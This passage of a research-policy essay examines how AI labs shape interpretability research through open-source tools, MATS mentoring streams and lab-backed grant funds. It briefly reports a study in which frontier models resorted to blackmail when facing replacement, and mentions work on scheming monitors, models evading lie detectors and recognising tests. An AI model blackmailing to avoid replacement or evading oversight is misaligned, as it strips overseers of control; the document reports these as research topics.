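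People outside these five organisations then took it up. OpenMOSS, another research group, extended the graphs to include attention, which the original method had held fixed. Researchers at Meta trained transcoders of a different design, and Hanna helped to adapt circuit-tracer to them. Michael Kenney, whose day job is in the physical sciences and machine learning, used a technique from systems biology to look for recurring patterns in the graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, a Neuronpedia newsletter by Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), covers all three projects. Kenney's is the clearest example of wider access, since he could load existing graphs from the website without training anything.

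Other researchers worked on making the graphs easier to produce or read. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposed grouping features automatically, because doing it by hand is slow. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) had a language model do the grouping and labelling, and tested this on 15 reference graphs from Hanna and colleagues. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training the transcoders. The German research ministry and three philanthropic funders helped pay for it, so public and charitable money also went into developing a method that a lab had popularised.

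The joint report may have encouraged some of this. Its list of open questions included whether researchers could automate the analysis of graphs and how well language models could interpret them. Later researchers worked on both questions. But labelling features by hand is tedious, so they could have thought of automating it without reading the list.

Some of the uptake also came from the people who built the tool. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen's study of whether models plan ahead, used circuit-tracer to find and label circuits. Hanna, the fellow, and Ameisen, his mentor, were still working together on Ameisen's method a year after the release. This is good evidence that the fellowship had a lasting effect on Hanna's agenda, but weaker evidence about researchers elsewhere.

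### What open models do to the choice of topic

Anthropic does not explain in its advert why it has fellows mainly use open-source models and public APIs, but the likely reason is security. Fellows in the pilot were not Anthropic employees, and a company that keeps its model weights secret has good reason not to share them with a new group of temporary researchers every few months.

Limiting which models interpretability fellows can use also limits which questions they can study. The original study of Claude 3.5 Haiku examined planning, hallucination and multi-step reasoning. In their joint report with the other organisations, Lindsey and colleagues found that both the behaviours and the mechanisms were often less "exciting" in small models. A fellow can't easily study how a model conceals a plan if the model she can inspect is too weak to make one.

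Fellows whose projects need only a model's answers have more freedom in choosing which models to study. One group tested 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where the models could read sensitive information and send emails. Some of the models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Researchers can run this experiment through a public API because it doesn't require recording activations. Even if nobody at Anthropic recommends it, a fellow who wants to work on the most capable models has a reason to study behaviour, while one who wants to do interpretability has a reason to choose a small model or build tools.

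The restriction also makes the work more useful to researchers who have no connection with a lab. Anyone can download Gemma-2-2B and check Hanna's result, but they can't check the original experiment on Claude. If Hanna and Piotrowski had spent their fellowship on Claude, they might have found something more impressive, but others would have had more trouble building on it.

### Wider access and a shared method

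The project widened access. Hanna and colleagues made it possible to run circuit-tracer on Google Colab's free computers, and recommended a graphics card with 15 gigabytes of memory for people who wanted to run Gemma-2-2B themselves. Neither option requires a lab's support. Neuronpedia also lets researchers upload graphs made with other software or other models, so they can use the website without using circuit-tracer.

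Anthropic said that it was releasing the tools so that anyone could build on its research. Researchers who upload their own graphs to Neuronpedia must use a file format that follows Anthropic's. *Circuit-Diff* (2026), a library for comparing graphs when researchers edit a fact in a model, uses an adapted copy of Anthropic's viewer and needs circuit-tracer to compute new graphs. The public version of *Circuit-Diff* works only with Gemma-2-2B, a model from 2024. Ready-made transcoders for that model have been available since circuit-tracer came out, while researchers who choose a different model may first have to train their own. This difference alone can lead researchers to study the same small model.

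Concentrating on one method matters more if that method misses important structure, and the joint report described a serious case. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task didn't recover this structure. They instead showed features that worked like entries in a lookup table, each covering a particular combination of numbers. Transcoders can match a model's output on every prompt and still lose the geometry that explains how the model produces it. If everyone studying arithmetic in models had relied on attribution graphs, they might have missed the helix.

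Lindsey and Nanda, who wrote the report's section on future work, suggested alternatives to attribution graphs: probes, tracing an answer back to the training data, reading a model's written reasoning, and simply observing its behaviour. This is some evidence that lab researchers don't promote only their own methods. But a newcomer could make an attribution graph on a website within seconds, while several of the alternatives were still open research problems.

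It is harder to say how much of this depended on the fellowship. EleutherAI independently wrote an open-source version at about the same time. Once Anthropic had published the method, outsiders would probably have had some free tool for it by the end of 2025 even if the fellows hadn't built one. The fellowship made the tool easier to use and supplied transcoders for models that many people could run, along with help from the method's inventors. This probably brought in people like Kenney, who might not have built the software themselves. For specialists at EleutherAI or Goodfire, the published method and conversations with Anthropic's staff probably mattered more.

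The project probably also broadened the range of methods in use at first. Hanna and colleagues observed that many researchers were training SAEs and similar networks but few were assembling the features into circuits, and the project moved some of them to circuits. The range could narrow if later fellows and their readers keep choosing the same graphs because the software is ready, even for questions like arithmetic where another method has already found more.

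## Who chooses the research question when lab researchers mentor in MATS

MATS, an independent non-profit, pays its fellows, but its mentors, many of whom work at labs, define the streams and choose whom to supervise. A fellow's research question may therefore come from a lab employee even though her pay doesn't come from a lab. In Anthropic's fellowship, the company both pays the fellows and draws up the list of projects.

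### Who pays

For the 12-week cohort starting in January 2027, MATS offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and covers housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical tracks can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, twice the limit on other tracks. In summer 2026 MATS offered each fellow $12,000 for computing for the 12 weeks, so an interpretability fellow's maximum has quadrupled within a year.

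| Place | Stipend per week | Computing per week | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | $1,250 | $1,000 | $2,250, plus housing, meals and travel |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical tracks | $1,600 | up to $4,000 | up to $5,600, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Anthropic fellowship, May and July 2026 | $3,850 | about $3,530 | about $7,380 |

If Anthropic's fellows pay for their own rent and food, the extras at MATS would have to be worth nearly $1,800 a week for the two offers to be worth the same. Someone with both offers has a financial reason to choose Anthropic, though probably not a strong one. When MATS surveyed its alumni before the winter 2023–24 programme, they said on average that they would have come for $2,160 a month, and 35% would have come without a stipend. The survey did not include people who had stayed away because of the stipend. Within MATS, a fellow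 gets the same stipend whether her mentor works at Anthropic or a charity.

MATS received about $20.9 million in cash in 2025, according to its *Financial Transparency* page. About 96% came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. Good Ventures' *MATS Research* (2025) records $2.3 million for fellows in the winter 2024–25 cohort to continue their projects after the main programme.

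MATS lists no frontier lab among its cash donors for 2024 or 2025. The labs gave it credits and free access to their products: about $35,000 worth from Anthropic in late 2024, $100,000 from Google in November 2025 and $120,000 from OpenAI in March 2026. MATS could replace these gifts much more easily than it could replace the labs' mentors.

### How MATS chooses its mentors

MATS had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in its summer 2025 cohort (MATS, 2025) and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. It has since moved from two cohorts a year to three.

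MATS called the way it chose mentors for winter 2024–25 a "chain of trust", in which advisers choose the mentors, mentors choose the fellows, and fellows often choose their projects. That winter, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to take 80. The staff drew up a list of about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. They included people from safety non-profits, policy think tanks, grantmaking organisations and the labs' own safety teams.

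The advisers mostly rated applicants in their own fields. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged 7 out of 10 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it thought its advisers might share some biases.

Labs therefore supply mentors and also have some say over who mentors. The extent of their influence is difficult to judge because MATS didn't name the advisers. One reader complained that he learned very little from knowing that somebody had worked at a lab, and asked for names so that specific people would be accountable for the choices.

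MATS has a reason to limit how many of its mentors come from labs. When its executives still chose the mentors themselves, they considered what each mentor would do without the programme. They thought MATS might add little for someone who could already recruit through a university or a company's hiring process. A well-known lab researcher could therefore lose a place to an independent researcher with equally good ideas. But the executives also valued research and mentoring experience, which many lab staff have.

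MATS names its mentors' employers on the pages for individual streams but gives no totals by employer in its announcements. In winter 2023–24, about a third of fellows had a mentor at a lab. More recently, MATS's *Anthropic* page lists 11 mentors in that company's stream. If the programme still has about 100 mentors, that stream accounts for roughly a tenth of them. Some Anthropic staff also mentor in other streams.

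The share of MATS fellows working on interpretability is also hard to track. It was 44% in winter 2023–24. A year later, interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of accepted mentors than of mentor applicants, but they had more fellows each than the average mentor, so the field's share of fellows was larger than its share of mentors.

At that time interpretability was one of five tracks. MATS now has seven, including biosecurity and policy, and none is for interpretability alone. Its recent announcements don't give interpretability's share. That share has probably fallen since 2024, because MATS set out to reduce it and has added fellows in unrelated subjects.

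### From application to project

Applicants to the Empirical track take one or two tests of coding and "research taste", meaning the judgement to pick good questions and drop bad ones. Those who pass apply to particular streams and rank them. Mentors then review the applications, often hold interviews or set further tests, and rank the applicants. MATS uses both rankings to match applicants with mentors.

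Applicants' preferences count, but mentors can be very selective. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of its 429 applicants, while individual mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33%. MATS said it let mentors be this selective mainly because they were the best judges of who would contribute to their research projects. MATS was assuming that mentors have projects in mind before fellows arrive.

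In the Anthropic stream, mentors pitch projects at the start of the programme, and fellows may pitch their own. Fellows try projects out for about a week before submitting their preferences. From the second week, they work on an assigned project under the mentor who pitched it, who has the main say in important decisions. Although a week is long enough to find out that a project is boring or that its code doesn't run, a newcomer can rarely develop a rival idea and persuade somebody to supervise it in that time.

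A fellow can also join this stream hoping to do interpretability and end up doing something else. Only three of the 11 mentors list interpretability as one of their fields: Trenton Bricken, Jack Lindsey and Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the study of truth directions in LLaMA-2. The stream's list of research areas includes scalable oversight, control and resistance to attacks, but "model internals" appears only in its introduction. Lindsey, who helped supervise circuit-tracer, now leads a team that studies how models represent things like emotions, personas and their own internal states. A fellow who works with him today would probably get a different sort of question from the one Hanna and Piotrowski got in 2025.

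Anthropic's mentors used to share a MATS stream with mentors from other organisations. MATS at one point advertised this stream as the *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*. In summer 2026, Anthropic ran the pitch session, but dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere could present projects. By the Autumn 2026 programme, the stream had become the Anthropic Stream. If only Anthropic's staff now pitch, fellows in the stream choose from a narrower list of projects, even though MATS as a whole offers more streams than before.

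Most mentors have less formal arrangements. When MATS surveyed the winter 2023–24 cohort, the most common answer was that the mentor "shaped" the fellow's research, rather than assigning a topic or presenting a list. One fellow said their mentor's advice on directions was consistently good and that they would have done far less valuable research alone. Another, whose mentor knew the project only in outline, thought the arrangement was great for intellectual freedom but would have liked more help.

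Far fewer mentors reported that MATS had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed this mainly to first-time mentors who expected too much from a ten-week programme. The shortfall is some evidence against the idea that mentors use MATS to get free labour for their agendas. However, a fellow who contributes little to a mentor's project in those ten weeks may still work on the same subject for the next five years.

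Two mentors' answers show why it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. One said that an ongoing project to benchmark interpretability methods would not have been done without MATS. Another guessed that without them as a mentor, two fewer people would have done a fellowship of this kind, and added that at least one of their fellows had an offer from a different mentor. That fellow would have done research anyway, perhaps on something quite different.

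Mentors keep some influence after the 12 weeks. Fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, which now pays $7,680 a month, and more than 80% of applicants get one. MATS (2026) bases the decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. Fellows should have a lot of autonomy during the extension, but they need the endorsement first, which gives them a reason to keep working on the mentor's preferred question during the initial 12 weeks.

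The research managers, who work for MATS rather than for a lab, offset this a little. MATS had noticed that fellows sometimes hid problems from mentors because the mentors would later evaluate them. Fellows can raise these problems with a manager instead, and one said that their manager had given them room to question their work. Managers are less able to propose a better research question, since 40% of the mentors who had a research manager thought the manager could use more research experience.

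### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda's stream is a good example of how a mentor's taste reaches newcomers, because he selects applicants in stages and tells them what he is looking for. He has worked with about 60 fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page.

Nanda asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, and to send him a write-up. He wants clear writing, scepticism and good judgement about which problems are interesting. He publishes a collection of papers and tutorials, which includes his own posts, and a long list of problems that he would like people to work on. He says he will be more excited by applications that match his interests, so somebody who badly wants a place would be sensible to choose from his list.

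The applicants he turns down also do the application task, and some have told him they enjoyed it so much that they decided to go into research. The application may therefore introduce more people to his questions than the fellowship does, though most applicants spend only a few days on it.

About 32 applicants go on to a five-week online exploration phase. MATS (2025) advertised a round in which this phase ran from February to early March 2026, and about eight people would continue to a 12-week research phase starting in June. Participants spend three weeks preparing part-time, mostly as they choose, and then two weeks working full-time in pairs on a short project. Nanda decides who continues based mostly on these projects. Of the people who didn't continue in the summer 2025 cohort, he helped eight to ten write papers, and five found other mentors in MATS.

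In the research phase, he meets each pair for an hour and a half a week while they write a paper. He sees his main job as giving them his judgement on which problem to choose, when to give up on it, and whether an experiment has ruled out other explanations. He thinks this judgement takes a long time to learn, because feedback is slow, but very little time to use. His taste affects the research most directly in these meetings, where one remark can set the direction of a paper that a fellow works on for 40 hours a week.

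But by then, Nanda has selected the fellows twice, partly for judgement he respects. If they agree with him at the end, he may have persuaded them or picked people who already agreed. Their backgrounds suggest that both happen. Five of his eight fellows in summer 2025 had done very little interpretability before, which fits Akash's view that newcomers' interests are still open. Other fellows have arrived with several good interpretability papers already written, so he is less likely to have given them their interests.

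The topics have changed a lot over the years. In winter 2023–24, Nanda taught his trainees the field's core techniques and SAEs. Their reading groups discussed four papers, three led by Anthropic and one by Redwood Research. This selection is close to the narrow reading Casper complained about, although the trainees also discussed whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all.

By August 2025, Nanda was telling applicants he was fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering models. He recommended starting with the obvious method and warned that it was easy to waste effort on SAEs when a simpler method would work as well. For the winter 2027 cohort, he accepts projects that don't look inside the model, such as reading its written reasoning and changing parts of it to see what happens. His other suggestions include detecting deception and using interpretability to stop models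 from recognising when someone is testing them.

So a newcomer who joined in 2023 was likely to learn SAEs, while someone with the same interests who joins in 2027 may never train one. Nanda worked for Google DeepMind the whole time, and the change came after he lost confidence in ambitious interpretability, so knowing his employer would not have been enough to predict what his fellows studied.

Fellows can also influence labs. Dunefsky and Chlenski were newcomers, working as fellows in Nanda's stream, when they wrote their paper on transcoders with him. The paper anticipated the attribution graphs that Anthropic, a different lab from Nanda's, published about nine months later.

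### Arthur Conmy's change of employer

If labs set their mentors' agendas, a mentor who changes employer should change topics. Arthur Conmy, a former MATS fellow, is a useful test case. He worked with Nanda at Google DeepMind, where he was among the engineers who first added probes to Gemini. MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page listed his employer as Google DeepMind in May 2026 and as Anthropic by August.

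The description of Conmy's stream stayed the same. The stream focuses on testing interpretability techniques on safety problems, which can include building benchmarks and comparing the techniques with simpler baselines. Conmy lists three areas he finds promising: interpreting models that reason at length before they answer, finding strange behaviour in models that nobody trained to behave strangely, and studying "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have an odd or harmful trait.

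This suggests that the agenda is Conmy's rather than either company's. He also runs his own stream in London and isn't among the 11 mentors in Anthropic's joint stream, so the move didn't require him to put his projects on the company's list.

The simplest objection is that nobody had updated the description of the stream. Somebody had replaced Conmy's biography and the list of his fields, but the new biography stresses SAEs, which the description doesn't mention, so the two may have been written at different times. Even if Conmy did check the description, a few months is not long for a new employer to influence him. The projects that his first fellows at Anthropic publish will be better evidence than the page.

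Earlier fellows may have influenced his interests. Before the move, he led MATS projects on interpreting reasoning models and on extracting hidden knowledge from model organisms, which correspond to two of his three areas. Mentors are likely to offer a topic again if they had a good experience with it.

Conmy says he helps choose the work by talking through project ideas with each fellow, and that he finds it easier to direct a project than to teach somebody to work fast. He therefore looks for people who already work fast and, ideally, have a good sense of what to do next. He also interviews people from Nanda's exploration phase whom Nanda can't take. This gives strong candidates another chance, but because both mentors belong to the same school of thought, it increases the number of people doing practical interpretability more than it widens the range of approaches.

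### Streams outside the labs

The clearest contrast within interpretability is with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley. ARC also wants to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour, but it seeks a systematic approach based in theory. It asks for a strong mathematical background, while mentors in the Anthropic stream generally want people who can run many experiments quickly, and Conmy wants fast execution. An applicant who likes proofs but writes code slowly might have no chance with either and be very welcome at ARC. Without ARC, she might leave the field or retrain as an experimentalist.

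Methods differ less between other streams. Staff at the non-profit Redwood Research pitched projects in the same session as Anthropic staff. Marks at Anthropic and Nanda at Google DeepMind are each interested in both techniques that use a model's internals and ways of questioning the model from outside. A newcomer who moved between these mentors would have to learn new topics but not new research methods.

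Mentors at non-profits and universities don't necessarily leave the research question more open than lab mentors do. At ARC, the mentor and fellow choose a project together, based on ARC's research goals and the fellow's preferences. A biosecurity mentor who runs an academic research group offers a short list of projects and is happy to hear other ideas, much like the Anthropic stream. Another biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude, subject to his agreement. In the stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. How much choice fellows get seems to depend more on the mentor's style than on whether the mentor works at a lab.

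Because MATS pays for nearly everything else, a mentor who doesn't work for a lab can offer most of what a lab mentor can. The fellow has the same stipend, room and research manager, can apply for the same extension, and may get more attention. ARC's fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and often for two or three. They work in ARC's offices and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. Conmy, by comparison, holds a one-hour group meeting each week and has other conversations as they come up.

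The mentor, however, needs a salary. A lab researcher can supervise fellows while the company pays him, whereas an independent researcher may have to raise a grant first. Mentoring also takes time from the mentor's own work. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that supervising one more fellow would have taken time from their own projects. This is harder for someone living on a one-year grant than for someone with a permanent job.

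Lab mentors can provide some things that mentors outside the labs can't. Conmy knows from experience what it took to put probes into a product that people use, and an academic who has only read about it will have trouble judging which problems come up in practice. Anthropic's mentors share software and other infrastructure, so their fellows can start experiments sooner. They can also introduce a fellow to colleagues who are hiring, which may matter more to her than the research question.

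## How much say AI developers keep over the grants they fund

Grant recipients stay at their own universities or non-profits, so the developer funding them has less day-to-day influence on them than a mentor has on a fellow. The developer can still decide which topics to request, which proposals to accept and what conditions to attach to the results. Developers have kept very different amounts of control over these decisions. OpenAI has run its own grant scheme. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have pooled money in a joint fund, and all but Google have also backed a larger fund that the British government runs.

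### OpenAI's own grants

In December 2023, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt offered $10 million for research on keeping AI systems safe once they are more capable than people. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* gave between $100,000 and $2 million to academic groups, non-profits and individuals. Graduate students could instead apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Applicants didn't need experience in alignment research.

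OpenAI wrote the list of topics it most wanted to fund. The first was weak-to-strong generalization, or how a strong model behaves when it learns from a weaker supervisor, such as a person. The second was interpretability, where OpenAI asked how researchers can understand a model's internals and whether they can use that understanding to build something like an "AI lie detector."

Almost any interpretability project would help with the first question, but a lie detector is a much more specific goal. It would probably be a probe, like the truth classifiers described earlier, and people could judge it by how often it caught a model lying. An applicant choosing between building a lie detector and studying how models add numbers could tell which one OpenAI had in mind. Still, the lie detector was only an example, and OpenAI invited work on many other subjects.

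One of the grants went to the University of Oxford for mechanistic interpretability research. According to the university's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), it would fund doctoral student Constantin Venhoff, whose own research agenda formed the core of the proposal. His supervisors were both at Oxford. Unlike an Anthropic fellow, Venhoff therefore didn't need anyone at the company funding him to pitch his topic or agree to supervise it.

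OpenAI had most of its influence at the selection stage. Oxford put the acceptance rate below 2%. Even if every applicant had proposed exactly what they wanted to study, OpenAI would still have decided which few proposals to fund.

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, and the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Both had contributed to the call for proposals. Oxford announced its grant six months later, so Venhoff's project still received the money. Staff departures disrupt grants less than fellowships, because a grant holder mostly needs the payments to continue, while a fellow whose mentor leaves halfway through may have to find another adviser or even another topic.

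### The developers' joint fund

The four companies that founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. The fund had over $10 million, some of it from Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropies. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first.

Pooling money should reduce the influence of each company's own preferences. If one company prefers probes and another prefers attribution graphs, neither can decide alone what gets funded. Pooling doesn't reduce the influence of preferences they share, however, and all four presumably want better ways to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Supporting independent, standardised evaluations was one of the fund's aims from the beginning.

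The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. Together, the projects received more than $5 million. The AI Safety Fund had asked for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, and none of the 11 titles mentions interpretability.

Apollo Research won one of these grants for "black box scheming monitors", tools that detect, without looking inside the model, when an AI agent is secretly working against its developer. Apollo also compiled the review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, so it had people who could have proposed work on model internals. It may have preferred the black-box project anyway, but a team that wanted this money had little reason to propose an interpretability project when the fund had asked for something else.

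In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum is the developers' own association, and it now manages money meant partly for independent tests of their models. It plans to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, which leaves applicants less room to propose their own questions.

The change of manager probably doesn't explain why interpretability is missing from the 11 titles, because the fund appears to have chosen the subjects of those calls while Meridian was still in charge. An independent manager doesn't help interpretability researchers much if the call is about another subject, such as biosecurity.

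### A government fund with developers' money

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Anthropic among the first backers, along with Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and several public research funders. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and the total had reached £27 million (about $36 million), more than OpenAI's own scheme and the AI Safety Fund combined.

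*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes how UK AISI chose among more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. It shortlisted 101 based on short proposals and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects won funding.

About seven in eight applications failed at the first stage, and about six in ten of those remaining succeeded at the second, so most of the selection happened early. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute had its "research sponsors" assess the short proposals and also assigned them to help shortlisted applicants refine their plans. It kept the sponsors off the final panel so that they couldn't argue for projects they had worked on. This rule is sensible, but the sponsors had already rejected most applicants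 and helped the rest revise their proposals by the time the panel met.

The institute also wrote the topic list, and said it chose to concentrate on areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, one of the backers, published its own French version of the call, which lists 11 areas, including interpretability, economics, cryptography and cognitive science (CIFAR, 2025).

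Its interpretability questions are more familiar. UK AISI's *Interpretability* begins with lie detection, the example OpenAI gave in 2023, and breaks it into smaller problems. One is whether all deceptive behaviour in a model must use the same internal mechanism, in which case a detector for that mechanism couldn't miss a lie. Another is whether a lie detector stops working if developers train a model against it, because the model might learn to evade the detector instead of becoming honest. A third is whether a probe that seems to track what the model believes actually tracks what the model thinks the user believes.

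The institute also wants cheaper ways to train SAEs, and tests of whether SAEs still work on models whose concepts are unlike human ones, such as superhuman chess models. It cites three papers, all from Anthropic, for the expensive methods that might greatly advance the field. Two are on SAEs, and the third is the one on attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its reading list for simple lie detection with probes includes Marks and Tegmark's university study.

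This overlap doesn't prove that the labs wrote the government's agenda. Lie detection would be useful to both regulators and companies, and anyone asking for better SAEs in 2025 would have had to cite Anthropic. But the institute has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, and they may well have brought some of their former colleagues' priorities.

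The winning projects are more varied than the interpretability list. UK AISI highlighted three, none of which involves examining the internals of a trained model. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses in plain language and another checks them. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the economics of incentives to study, among other things, what an AI system should remember about its users. A Stanford team is working on a training method with more predictable results. Of two other Stanford projects, one concerns a mathematical model of how training produces a misaligned system, and the other concerns the data needed to learn people's honest preferences.

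The ELLIS Institute (2026) won two years of funding for five researchers to study whether models can tell that someone is testing them. This is closer to interpretability, since UK AISI's list of interpretability problems includes detecting and preventing such awareness. The list cites earlier work by Sahar Abdelnabi, one of the project's leaders, on altering a model's internal representation of being tested, so Abdelnabi didn't get the topic from the list. As with Venhoff at Oxford, the funder seems to have found someone already interested in a question it liked.

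These six examples are too few to estimate how much of the £27 million went to interpretability, especially as UK AISI picked its three to illustrate the range. But they suggest that the fund would pay for work quite unlike what the labs do. A Yale economist is also less likely than a young interpretability researcher to be considering a job at Anthropic.

### What the backers can still influence

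OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund's total. The company said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence selection and would only increase the number of already vetted projects the fund could support.

Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and OpenAI's contribution didn't become public until February 2026, so applicants had no particular reason to write proposals that would please OpenAI.

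Anthropic's position was different because every applicant could see that it was a backer. The rules also gave donors more power than "arm's length" suggests. UK AISI told applicants in *How to apply* that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" at the final stage. OpenAI said it stayed out of the selection, but the rules didn't require donors to do so. Relying on donors' restraint is a weaker safeguard than barring them from seeing the proposals.

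Companies can also have a say through the fund's seven expert advisers, who UK AISI says will guide the project's "direction and research focus". One adviser, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which gives Google a link to the fund's research focus even though it isn't a backer. Another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board of OpenAI in August 2024. OpenAI paid £5.6 million into the fund and disclaimed any say in selection. The other advisers include university professors and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Two people with company ties can't easily control a group of seven, and the advisers don't choose individual projects.

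OpenAI said frontier labs were uniquely placed to do research that needs the most capable models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders could explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". It mentioned complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography as topics for the fund, but not interpretability.

OpenAI was generous in one way, since it was paying for research that might show its own approach to be wrong. The arrangement is less encouraging for outsiders who want to run large experiments on model internals. If labs keep the work on frontier models to themselves and pay outsiders for theory, independent researchers may be free to choose their questions but still unable to check what the labs report about their largest models.

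### Wish lists and credits

Developers can influence outside research without giving anyone a grant, by publishing lists of research directions they recommend. Anthropic has published one called "Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions", and other organisations have similar lists. A list takes little effort to write, and nobody has to follow it.

Public funders then direct applicants to these lists of research topics. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* suggested that applicants look at lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research "for ideas", and CIFAR linked to Anthropic's recommendations in its funding call.

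The institute listed problems for applicants but said it was also excited about other projects. It warned applicants not to assume that the areas it described in most detail were the most important, since much of the difference in detail came from what its staff and collaborators had worked on so far. An experienced researcher might act on that advice, but a newcomer is more likely to choose a detailed problem with a reading list over a subject that gets one vague paragraph.

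Funders also donate computing and model access. Amazon offered the Alignment Project up to £5 million in cloud credits. An interpretability researcher can use these to load an open-weight model and record its activations, so the credits restrict her choice of supplier more than her choice of question. The project also offers API credits, but these are little use for recording activations, so a researcher with no other computing budget has a reason to study models' outputs instead.

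### Who has the most freedom

| | OpenAI's Fast Grants | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | OpenAI | Meridian Institute until 2025, then the Frontier Model Forum | UK AISI |
| Who writes the topic list | OpenAI | The fund, in calls on set subjects | UK AISI, with guidance from outside advisers |
| Who picks the projects | OpenAI | The fund, after a review | UK AISI's sponsors, then a panel and a board; backers may also score |
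| Who sees results first | The call sets no rule | The announcement sets no rule | Usually the research sponsor, in monthly calls |

Of these, the Alignment Project gives an established researcher the most choice of research question. Its list of topics is the broadest, it accepts both theory and experiments, and no single company decides what to fund. The AI Safety Fund gives the least choice, because a proposal must fit one of a few subjects to be considered.

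OpenAI's scheme may have been better for beginners. It offered graduate students their own fellowship and welcomed people new to alignment. UK AISI required lead applicants to have an employment contract with the host organisation, which ruled out most doctoral students, so a student would usually have needed a professor to apply on her behalf. It also said that people without evidence of successful research were less likely to win funding.

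The Alignment Project also monitors the work more closely. It generally pays monthly in arrears, after the researcher reports on agreed milestones. This protects public money but makes it harder to abandon a disappointing SAE project in the third month and try something else. Researchers own what they produce, but the Alignment Project gets a free licence to use it and to let others use it.

The institute said any restrictions on publication would depend on the funder and the type of project, and told applicants to check before releasing results. Some companies in the coalition have a commercial interest in what the research finds. A researcher would want to know before signing whether a backer could delay a paper reporting that her probe failed on the backer's model, but she can't tell from the institute's statement because the terms vary by case.

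Applicants can try to guess what a fund's donors like even if those donors have no say in its decisions. Suppose a researcher would rather study how models do arithmetic, but thinks that proposing a lie detector would raise her chance of a grant from 5% to 10%. She has a reason to change topics even if no one at any company asks her to. The Alignment Project reduced this pressure a little by letting people submit several distinct proposals, but a busy academic might still write only the one more likely to be funded.

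Every proposal had to pass an "actionable" test, which included how the research fitted the needs of industry or regulators. The institute gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, so hundreds of people had to guess why they had failed. If they decided that the fund wanted more practical projects, they might change their next proposal even if the real problem was the budget.

OpenAI has paid into all three schemes, and Schmidt or the philanthropy he co-founded has also supported all three. A researcher who takes a rejected idea to another fund will meet different reviewers, but she may reasonably suspect that some of the donors have the same tastes. She also has fewer chances to apply than she might have expected. When the grants were announced in February 2026, the UK government promised a second round that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard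 AI development*. UK AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

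## Whether philanthropic funders set a different agenda from the labs

Researchers whose ideas don't suit the developers, or the funds those developers back, can apply to a foundation. Coefficient Giving (known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025) and Schmidt Sciences have both published detailed calls for interpretability research. Neither trains frontier models, so they can fund work that no lab would choose. The commitments they require from applicants help show how far they do so.

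### Open Philanthropy's university grants

In April 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a batch of grants for alignment research on deep learning. Six of the recipients worked on interpretability: David Bau (Northeastern University), Eugene Belilovsky (Concordia), Ruth Fong (Princeton), Surya Ganguli (Stanford), Roger Grosse (Toronto) and Yonatan Belinkov (Technion). Another 18 worked on subjects such as human feedback and honesty in AI systems.

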